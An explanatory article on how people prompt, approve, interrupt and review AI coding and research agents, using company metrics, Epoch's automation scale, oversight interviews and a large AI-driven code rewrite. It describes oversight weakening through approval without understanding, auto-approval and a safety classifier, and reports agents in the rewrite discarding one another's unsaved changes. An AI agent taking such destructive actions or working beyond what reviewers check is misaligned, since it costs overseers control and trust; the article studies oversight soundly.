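# How long people will keep prompting and checking AI-generated work, and what follows as their role shrinks

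## What does it mean for a person to be in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person whose instruction, decision or approval an automated system needs before it can continue. The phrase has become common because AI systems now do much of the work that people used to do at a keyboard. This shift is well advanced in software, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). People at these companies still tell the systems what to do and check the results, but they have begun to hand over parts of both jobs. How long they will keep doing the rest matters for employment and for safety, since a person who checks a system's work is one of the safeguards against its mistakes.

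Technology executives often promise that there will always be humans in the loop. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, found three different meanings in that promise, and a company could keep it in one sense while breaking it in the other two. Sometimes it means that the AI system is an assistant that does nothing until a person instructs it. Sometimes it means that the system works alone but hands back control at certain moments. Operator, an early OpenAI system for running errands on the web, could book a restaurant table but left the user to type in passwords and card details. And sometimes it means that a person reviews the finished work.

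### Five steps, and one change to a payment system

A piece of work has five steps: choosing the goal, specifying what result would meet it, doing the work, checking the result and accepting responsibility for it.

An imaginary online shop sometimes charges a customer twice because her phone loses its connection just after she presses "pay" and then resends the request. The goal is to stop the double charges, and the specification has to define what counts as the same payment. If the rule is "same order number", a customer who deliberately orders two identical gift cards in a row is correctly charged for both. If the rule is "same card and same amount within ten minutes", the system refuses her second order. Both rules stop the double charges, so the difference is easy to miss.

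In 2021 an engineer did nearly all of this by hand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes people at the company writing code and documents on laptops between 2021 and 2023, like people elsewhere in the industry. At the shop, the head of payments read the complaints and chose the goal. The engineer worked out the rule, wrote the code and ran tests, which are small programs that run the code on a known case and compare the result with the right answer. Then she opened a pull request.

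A pull request is a proposed change to software that many people share. The shop's software is a large collection of text files, and nobody edits the working version directly. The engineer edits a copy and submits the differences, typically with deleted lines in red and new lines in green. A colleague reads them, comments on particular lines, perhaps asks what happens to the customer with the two gift cards, and then merges the change into the shared version or rejects it. This process, called code review, works much like suggested edits in a shared document, except that an accepted edit here affects real payments. Review catches mistakes, and it also means a second person knows what has changed. Bodkin and colleagues treat it as mainly an exercise in comprehension, and cite earlier research in which reviewers said understanding the change was their main difficulty.

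By 2024 the same engineer had a chatbot open beside her editor. She described the function she wanted, got back twenty lines, pasted them into her file, ran the tests and pasted the error message back into the chat. The chatbot did part of the third step, carrying out the change. She still did most of that step and all of the others, because the chatbot had access only to what she pasted and worked only when she sent a message.

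In 2026 she uses an agent, an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal without a new instruction for each one, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. freeCodeCamp's handbook for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes a system that reads the existing code, edits files, runs commands and works through a task to the end, while the person directs it, verifies its output and makes the decisions that need judgment. So the engineer writes, "Some customers pay twice for one order. Find out why and fix it." The agent searches the records, finds the repeated request, picks a rule for recognising duplicates, and writes the code and the tests.

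The agent also does much of the checking. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, advises users to give it a way to verify its work. InfoQ (2026) reports that his own agent opens a browser, tries out the changed page and keeps revising until it works, so the code is already in good shape when an engineer reads the pull request. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged.

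The people at the shop still choose the goal, and the engineer still does the final review and approves the work. She now contributes only a complaint and a request to the specification, and the agent chose the rule about duplicates. This fits Anthropic's report that its own engineers supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method. Responsibility has not moved, so if the shop starts refusing honest orders, the head of payments will be held to account, as in 2021.

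Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for organisations to the software development life cycle (SDLC), describes how the delay moves to planning, reviewing, testing and releasing once code is quick to write, because those steps still run at human speed. Traditional controls also assume that a person performs every step.

### In, on and out of the loop

At any of these steps, a person can be in the loop, on it or out of it. She is in the loop if the work cannot proceed until she acts. She is on the loop if the system proceeds by itself while she watches and may step in. She is out of the loop if the system proceeds and nobody checks its work in time to change the outcome.

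Suppose the payment change is ready for release. If the release waits for the engineer to press a button, she is in the loop. If it goes out automatically while she watches a graph of charges and can reverse it, she is on the loop. If it goes out at three in the morning and she reads a summary at nine, she is out of the loop, at least for those six hours. If she does nothing, the change waits in the first case and goes out in the second, which is a simple way to tell "in" from "on."

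Speed can move a person from on the loop to out of it without anyone deciding on the change. In a discussion that Axios quotes, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he had never heard anyone argue for letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or against letting it intercept incoming missiles, where the response must be very fast. He placed between these two cases a plane on its way to bomb South Korea, with no time for a human decision. An officer with a stop button is nominally on the loop in such a case, but she is out of it if the interception takes less time than reading the screen. The engineer watching her graph is also out of the loop if a bad rule can refuse a thousand orders before she looks up.

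A person's place in the loop can vary by task and over time. An engineer may approve every release without reading any of the code, which puts her in the loop for approval but not for code review. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes engineers who switch within a single day between steering an agent closely, giving it a bounded task, and stepping in only when something goes wrong.

### Measuring how much of a task AI does

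Forecasts of when people will leave the loop have mostly relied on things that are easy to measure. A prominent example is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The system itself may take far less time. To find a system's time horizon, METR gives it tasks that it has already paid programmers to do and timed. Understanding AI gives the example of writing special code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes a human programmer about eight hours. A system fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and no shop would accept that failure rate from its payment system without a check.

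Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes a different weakness in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The piece, by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, argues that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. Denain, Kwon and Ho propose to list what AI researchers do and rate each item. They base the idea on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET itself is far too coarse for this purpose, since one of its entries for computer scientists amounts to analysing problems and developing solutions that involve hardware and software.

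Epoch's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run" includes watching a training run (the long computation that produces a model), catching problems and fixing them. Where two parts of a task might plausibly pass to AI at very different times, the list has a separate entry for each. The categories correspond roughly to the first four steps of the payment change. Responsibility has no category of its own, which is reasonable because answering for a result is not a task that a person completes.

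Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5. Epoch wrote the scale for AI research, but it can describe the payment change as well:

| Level | Part played by AI | The payment change at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | None | The engineer writes and tests everything herself |
| 1, marginal | Occasional help with looking things up, ideas or wording; the work itself stays as it was | She asks a chatbot what one of the bank's error codes means |
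| 2, assists | Real gains on parts of the task; the person mostly drives and reviews everything | A chatbot drafts a function, which she corrects and pastes in |
| 3, collaborates | Large pieces under close direction; the person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | She sets the rule for duplicates; an agent writes the code and the tests to her instructions, and she fits them together |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a broad request; the person supervises, corrects course and approves | She passes on the complaint, the agent does the rest, and she approves the pull request |
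| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the complaints, fixes the fault and releases the fix |

Epoch's authors call the ratings quite subjective. They also concede that a list based on how people work now could miss the point if AI systems end up doing research differently. For example, an AI system may never need to write a memo of key findings if it can inform other systems in another way. Companies have adopted the scale anyway. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026.

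### Approval without understanding

At level 4 a person still approves the output, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition does not require her to understand it. The engineer can do all three of her tasks at this level without understanding the output. She can supervise by watching a progress display, correct the agent's course by telling it that a test has failed, and approve the change because the tests now pass and the test shop takes the money once when she presses "pay" twice. She never needs to learn that the agent chose the ten-minute rule, and the customer with two gift cards finds out before she does.

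Another engineer might read every line, spot the rule and have it changed before approving the work, which would also count as level 4. At level 3, the person makes the decisions and joins the pieces, which she can hardly do without knowing what the pieces are for. By level 4 that understanding has become optional, and the rating does not record whether the person has it.

Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless", which is a little too strong. People approve plenty of things they could not explain, and an approval based on good tests is worth roughly as much as the tests. But then the protection comes from the tests, and the engineer's signature adds little.

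Cherny's "Steps of AI Adoption", posted on 16 July 2026, describes how a whole organisation works, whereas Epoch rates single tasks. According to Bodkin and colleagues, his step 3 relies on automatic reviews and on control over what goes into the agents, and people manage by exception, looking only at flagged cases. At step 4, which he calls "AI-native", Claude starts most of the hundreds or thousands of agents that run, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3 and moving toward step 4.

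Cherny's step 4 involves a person much less than Epoch's level 4 does. Under Epoch's definition, a person makes the request and approves the result, so she is in the loop at both ends. In Cherny's scheme, most requests no longer come from a person, and ordinary output passes without her approval, so she is on the loop at best. Whether she sees a problem then depends largely on what counts as an exception. An alarm for double charges would not flag the ten-minute rule, because the rule does stop double charges. The refused orders would reach a person only if someone had set an alarm for those too.

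### Prompting, checking, direction and responsibility

"How long will people remain in the loop?" is therefore four questions, and they can have different answers.

Prompting is telling a system what to do, and people need to do it as long as they know something about the task that the system cannot find out. Checking is worthwhile as long as a person catches errors that tests and automated reviewers miss, and those errors would cost more than her time. The two can end in either order, since an engineer can write a careful specification and never read the code, or let agents respond to complaints unprompted and still read every change they propose herself.

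Direction means deciding which goals to pursue, what counts as success and when to stop. It is easy to confuse with prompting, since both can be a sentence typed to a machine. Anthropic illustrates the difference with an engineer's career. A beginner gets a task, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience she gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. An agent that can take on a goal needs far less prompting than one that can take on only a task, but somebody still has to decide what to build.

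Unlike the other three, responsibility does not depend mainly on what AI systems can do. Even if the shop stopped reading its code this year and stopped writing prompts the year after, its customers would still expect a person to be accountable for their money.

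## How much of the work do AI systems now do at leading AI companies?

The simplest measure is the share of a company's new code that AI writes, and it has risen fast. Google put its share at 25% in October 2024 and 75% in April 2026. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives an intermediate figure of 50% for Alphabet, Google's parent company. OpenAI also reports 75% or more, according to Bodkin and colleagues.

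Anthropic measures something slightly different, the share of lines merged into its production software that its records can attribute to Claude. It says this share rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when it released a preview of Claude Code, to more than 80% in May 2026. The company's leaders have also estimated 90% or more, the figure in The Decoder's headline *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That estimate includes scripts and experimental code, which may never reach a customer. Anthropic considers its 80% figure cautious because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes files that other programs, not people, generated.

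The gap between Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% means little because the two companies define their figures so differently. The rise in each company's own figures over time is much better evidence.

### Why a share of code is not a share of work

Suppose the agent's fix to the online shop's payment system is 200 lines long, mostly tests, and the engineer writes one of those lines herself, the rule for recognising a duplicate payment. AI has then written 99.5% of the code, but the engineer has made the decision that determines whether the customer with two gift cards gets her order.

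Writing code also takes up only part of an engineer's time. Suppose she spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week on it, and the other 28 on complaints, planning, review and releases. If an agent does all the coding instantly, she can finish her old week's work in 28 hours, which makes her about 1.4 times as productive. In general, if AI takes over a fraction *p* of the working time and does that part *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With *p* at 0.3, the speedup can't exceed 1.43, however large *s* becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic applies it to its own work, reporting that human code review became a bottleneck once its engineers began to produce more code. Going beyond the limit requires raising *p*, by handing over some of the other 28 hours as well.

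AI's share of code can also rise without people writing any less. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude's share were exactly 80%, the remaining fifth would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024, so these two published figures don't establish that engineers write less by hand. They almost certainly do, since Claude's share is above 80% and one employee reported having written no code for about five months. But we can't tell from the percentage alone how much of the work AI took over from people and how much nobody would otherwise have done.

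Claude does plenty of work at Anthropic that people would probably not have done otherwise. In April 2026, it delivered over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. A manager would probably not have assigned someone to it for that long, so although the fixes are valuable, they shouldn't be counted as four years of labour saved.

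### How much more does each person get done?

Code merged per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. The timing suggests that the agents caused the increase. Anthropic nevertheless calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. An agent that writes 200 lines where a careful engineer would write 50 looks four times as productive on this measure, and its code may be harder to maintain.

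Employees' own estimates are lower. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimates should exclude extra work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. It suspects that many respondents did not think carefully about the question, and it cites research by METR in which software developers overestimated how much AI helped them. Respondents also had to imagine how much they would have produced without AI, since few of them are likely to have worked without it for much of the previous year.

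In October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what colleagues had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both figures came from informal Slack polls. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, treated them as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was because respondents put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company.

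Delegated tasks can speed up much more than research as a whole. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. A researcher may set up experiments four times as fast but still have to wait for shared chips to run them. She may also spend the time she saves on experiments that were not worth running before. The staff polls are better read as estimates of *s* in Amdahl's formula, the speedup of the delegated part of a job, than as estimates of the overall speedup.

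### How much of the work does AI lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which is meant to cover research and development as a whole. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the index, which applies Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 to Anthropic's own tasks. Claude models rate the tasks using internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and the index gives the share of work at each level.

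Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or higher. That figure includes the 26%, so at least 64% was at level 3, where a person directs the AI closely and makes the decisions. AI merely helped or played no part in less than 10% of the work. Mint notes that none of the measured work reached level 5, or full autonomy.

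In August, the typical piece of work at Anthropic was a collaboration in which a person closely directed the AI. METR found much the same in the autumn. Staff told its researchers that progress came mainly from people working with AI assistance, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but a measure with a threshold can rise quickly when many tasks are just below it. Suppose an engineer used to set the rule for duplicate payments herself and let the agent write the rest. If she now lets the agent choose the rule too, and reviews the result, the task moves from level 3 to level 4. If thousands of people at a company make this small change in the same six months, its index will jump. The jump is still informative, because the decision they hand to the agent is often the most important one.

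The share of work that AI leads also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose an engineer completes ten tasks in a 40-hour week, and agents lead three of them, each a small repair that would have taken her an hour. AI leads 30% of her work by number of tasks but 7.5% by hours. An index has to use some such unit, and a reader who takes "26% of the work" to mean 26% of the hours, the difficulty or the value is adding an assumption.

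The raters add further uncertainty, because a model reading Slack sees what people wrote about their work, which is often a poor account of how they did it. If the engineer posts "Claude fixed the double charges" and leaves out the hour she spent on the rule, the rating will probably be too high. If she reports the fix as her own, it will be too low. Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across companies, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

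In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". The next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Of the five steps of a piece of work, the intern does the third and much of the fourth. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

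By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, consumed more than $600 of AI processing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

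An agent-workday measures how long an agent runs, though, which is a poor guide to how much work it does. At Anthropic, an agent took about two hours to find the obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, a search that would normally have taken two to three days. Another agent could spend the same two hours on a dead end. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, which makes the agents' own effect hard to isolate, as eWeek points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

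A drop in requests for help from colleagues is perhaps more convincing evidence. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions, so the researchers seem to have found help elsewhere. OpenAI also reports that posts to one of its main internal support channels fell, with no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people.

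OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's task categories and found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That fits the picture of an intern, but counting tokens exaggerates the resemblance, because a decision to abandon a project can fit in a sentence, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of tokens. An AI system could influence many plans while writing very little about them.

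### How often do the agents succeed?

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks whose outcome could not be established. When tasks were grouped by how long a person would have needed, success rates generally rose in several groups between January and July 2026. The agents still needed a good deal of steering, particularly on harder tasks. Over the latest six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

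That figure covers only successful tasks. If agents succeeded on 60% of all the tasks, a number chosen only for illustration, and more than half of those successes needed help, then agents completed fewer than 30% of the tasks on their own. A task of four to eight hours is also well short of the "few days" in OpenAI's definition of an intern. The definition is still accurate, since it requires only human direction and sets no success rate, but it doesn't mean that an agent can be left to work alone for days like a new colleague.

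Anthropic uses a stricter definition of success. A Claude model judges each Claude Code session, and a session counts as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer is unsure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026. That was 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier, which implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025. Anthropic warns that changes in what people ask for can move these rates in the short term.

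Anthropic's figure of 76% without corrections and OpenAI's finding that most successes on long tasks needed a person measure different things. Anthropic's category depends on how open-ended a problem is, and OpenAI's depends on how long it would take a person. An investigation with no obvious answer can take an hour, while a well-specified piece of engineering can take all day. The findings also involve different models and judges, so comparing them cannot establish which company's agents are better.

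A session without corrections is also weaker evidence of success than it seems, because the user may have missed a mistake. If the shop's engineer accepts the ten-minute rule without noticing it, a judge reading the session could reasonably rate it a success. Complaints about the refused gift cards arrive days later, and no one goes back to change the rating.

Success rates at both companies also depend on what people choose to delegate. METR gives every model the same tasks, but researchers at the companies pick their own, and OpenAI reports that its researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level work. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because a four-hour task can be routine or obscure. If researchers give better agents harder problems, the success rate can understate how much the agents have improved. People would then still have to step in, because they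 would keep giving agents tasks near the limit of the agents' abilities, where failures are common.

### What self-reporting can distort

The companies report nearly all of these numbers themselves. Each chooses what to count, when to publish and, in several cases, which of its own models does the judging. Companies that sell coding agents gain from a high share of AI-written code. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, which gives investors a reason to care about its figures.

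Some of the errors are underestimates. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. A company has reason to sound modest if it faces calls to slow down or wants to keep its methods from competitors. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models.

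Outside review has so far only partly solved the problem. Anthropic had the right to black out non-public information in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but readers cannot check the reasoning behind them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded this in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He defended the deletions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and added that even from the inside it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

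### Measures that would say more

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation in AI research and its effects. They argue that existing evidence consists mostly of tests of software engineering, which leave out much of research, and that there is little data on consequences, such as how often errors made by AI escape human review. Some of the proposals are refinements of what companies already do, including staff surveys and randomised trials that compare people with AI. Others would fill gaps that a share of code leaves open:

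| Measure | What a company would track | Why it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | How researchers divide their hours among tasks | Shows which steps people have really stopped doing |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Where AI contributes to important choices | Captures influence that takes few lines or tokens |
| Researcher headcount | How many researchers the company employs | Helps to tell replacement from extra output |
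| Capital share | The part of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of labour | Follows money, which is harder to inflate than lines of code |
| AI permission lists | What AI systems may do | Shows how much authority people have handed over |
| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Which defects got through, how serious they were and how long they went unnoticed | Tests whether human and automated review works |

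None of these measures would be enough alone. Headcount can grow at an expanding company even as AI takes over much of each job, and the capital share can rise because chips become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to read the measures together. They would be seriously concerned if AI's part in high-stakes decisions and defects in AI-generated work both grew, even though either change alone might be harmless. They suggest companies could report the more sensitive numbers confidentially to auditors or governments.

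Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computing power. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of human time without much computing, so the 6% may understate the effort.

Bodkin and colleagues object that measures like Chan's lag behind events and have no agreed danger level. For example, nobody has specified what capital share should make a company stop and reconsider. They also point out that an intervention rate like OpenAI's does not show whether the person who stepped in understood the code or merely saw an error message. Records of researchers' time would have the same weakness, but they would answer the more basic question of how people use the time AI saves them. An engineer whose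 agents write all her code might spend the 12 hours she saves on studying their changes or on starting more agents, and her share of AI-written code would be 100% in both cases.

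## How often do people still instruct, interrupt and approve AI agents?

People can direct an AI agent by giving it a task, answering when it asks permission for a step, or stopping it partway through. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the few detailed public records of how often they do these things. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, where the company can follow whole sessions, and from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so a Claude model sorted them.

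### How long does an agent run before a person acts?

Anthropic timed each turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and that barely changed in the months before the study came out in February 2026. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

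Run length is only a rough measure of independence, because a faster model looks less independent when it finishes the same work sooner, and because the mix of users keeps changing. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suspects that this was partly due to the new users and partly due to people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

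The earlier growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were letting agents do less than the models could already handle. Anthropic also found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is weaker evidence, because better models could produce both changes without any shift in trust.

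### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Claude Code originally required approval by default before it wrote any file or ran any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users could choose to approve everything automatically. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

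Suppose the engineer at the online shop gives an agent 100 turns of work, each with 20 steps. If she reviews the steps one by one, she clicks 2,000 times. She can stop a bad step by refusing it, so she interrupts only five times. If she approves everything automatically, she can object before a turn ends only by interrupting, and she does so nine times. Her interruptions nearly double, but apart from writing prompts, she acts 9 times instead of 2,005.

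Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The rates of automatic approval and interruption are averages over all experienced users, and many of their sessions still involve manual approval, so the people who approve automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. The study also counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it was published had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have trusted agents more from the start.

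Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. If the agent asks the engineer whether duplicates should mean "same order number" or "same card within ten minutes", she can specify the rule by picking an option instead of writing it out. But this depends on the agent asking, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

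Among businesses using the API, human involvement also fell as tasks became harder. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as finding unknown security flaws. The figure for all actions was 73%. These are upper limits, because the model that sorted the data sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

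### Approving plans instead of steps

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so approving 97% of them isn't necessarily careless, although Anthropic suspects that many people click out of habit. Plans also give people more to object to. An engineer might find the ten-minute rule in the second line of a plan, but wouldn't see it in a request to edit the payments file.

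Many users had already cut down on approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval prompts switched off.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. An automated classifier checks each action and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. Users therefore monitor ordinary steps and step in only for exceptions. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

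Two Anthropic employees told the software developer Simon Willison that "almost every single person" at the company already used auto mode. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attack.

The new default makes the February figures hard to extend, because users had to choose automatic approval at the time. The classifier checks for danger rather than mistakes. It would probably let the agent write the ten-minute rule into the shop's code, because the engineer asked the agent to edit that file.

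### Handing over a task or working through it together

Outside coding tools, the best-known figures on delegation come from Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude. It distinguishes automation, in which the user hands over a task, from augmentation, in which the user learns, gets feedback or works through the task with Claude. The September 2025 edition classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on the Claude.ai chat site. Anthropic (2026) reported in the January edition that augmentation had risen slightly to just over half of chats, while automation still made up most API use.

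The gap arises because a business that uses Claude to sort invoices can write the instruction once and have its software send it with every invoice. Nobody is present to discuss the results, whereas a person using a chat window can easily ask for another version.

The small rise in augmentation among chat users doesn't show that people are delegating less. If they move the work they delegate most into other tools, the remaining chats will look more collaborative even if people delegate as much as before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that, in data from February 2026, coding was shifting from chat to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share. Newer editions also group conversations differently. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) combines chats with conversations in Cowork, a product meant to make agents more accessible,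 so its combined figures are not directly comparable with older ones for chat alone.

### What a log leaves out

Like Epoch AI's ratings, logs don't record whether the person who clicked "approve" understood the action or even read the request. Interruptions are also hard to interpret. Claude classified 32% of them as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as happening because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. With API traffic, Anthropic can't see whether someone later reviews the result in the customer's own system, or whether an action was real or part of a test.

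Interviews can fill in some of this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, questioned 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, then grouped the answers by theme. They found four kinds of oversight:

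- setting limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent may never delete;
- planning with the agent, which includes dividing the task into small pieces and sometimes writing the crucial lines of code by hand;
- watching the agent while it works;
- reviewing the result.

The researchers acknowledge that the order partly reflects the questions. Still, much of the oversight took place before the agent had done anything. One developer called the file of standing instructions for the agent "the most important asset", while others left the default settings alone.

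Hardly any of the interviewees watched their agents work. This can be consistent with Anthropic's description of experienced users as monitoring and interrupting, because a developer who interrupts 9% of turns leaves the rest alone, and there is little to watch in a 45-second turn. The interviewees also gave their agents small tasks, so they could wait for the result. When an agent went astray, some found it hopeless to redirect, and one would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

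Reviewing the result took more effort, and the developers had found four ways to reduce it: they treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. Their review would look thorough in a log, and they said of it, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

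The study had 17 participants, mostly at one company, so it can't show how common these habits are. They were experienced and worked at well-funded firms, so the researchers expect others to find oversight harder. The interviews also took place before the agents of 2026, which people leave running for much longer.

### One supervisor and half a million lines

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to rewrite Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, in 11 days. He estimated that the work would take a small team a year. The agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig code in Rust, a programming language that rules out many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. Sumner used about 50 agent workflows, each a repeating cycle in which some agents wrote or repaired code and others reviewed it. He discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works at Anthropic, which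 owns Bun, and that he used an unreleased Claude model.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a rulebook. Agents traced the code to compile a second document, on how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Sumner read both, then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread to every file, according to Anthropic's guide to such projects (2026).

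Two minutes into the full run, the agents began undoing one another's work with commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes. Sumner had Claude add a rule against those commands to the workflow, then split the work into four parts with 16 agents each. At its peak, the system produced about 1,300 lines a minute. The translation took about two days, and when it was finished, none of the code ran. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, agents spent another 12 hours or so on roughly 1,600 compilation errors, then worked on the failing tests.

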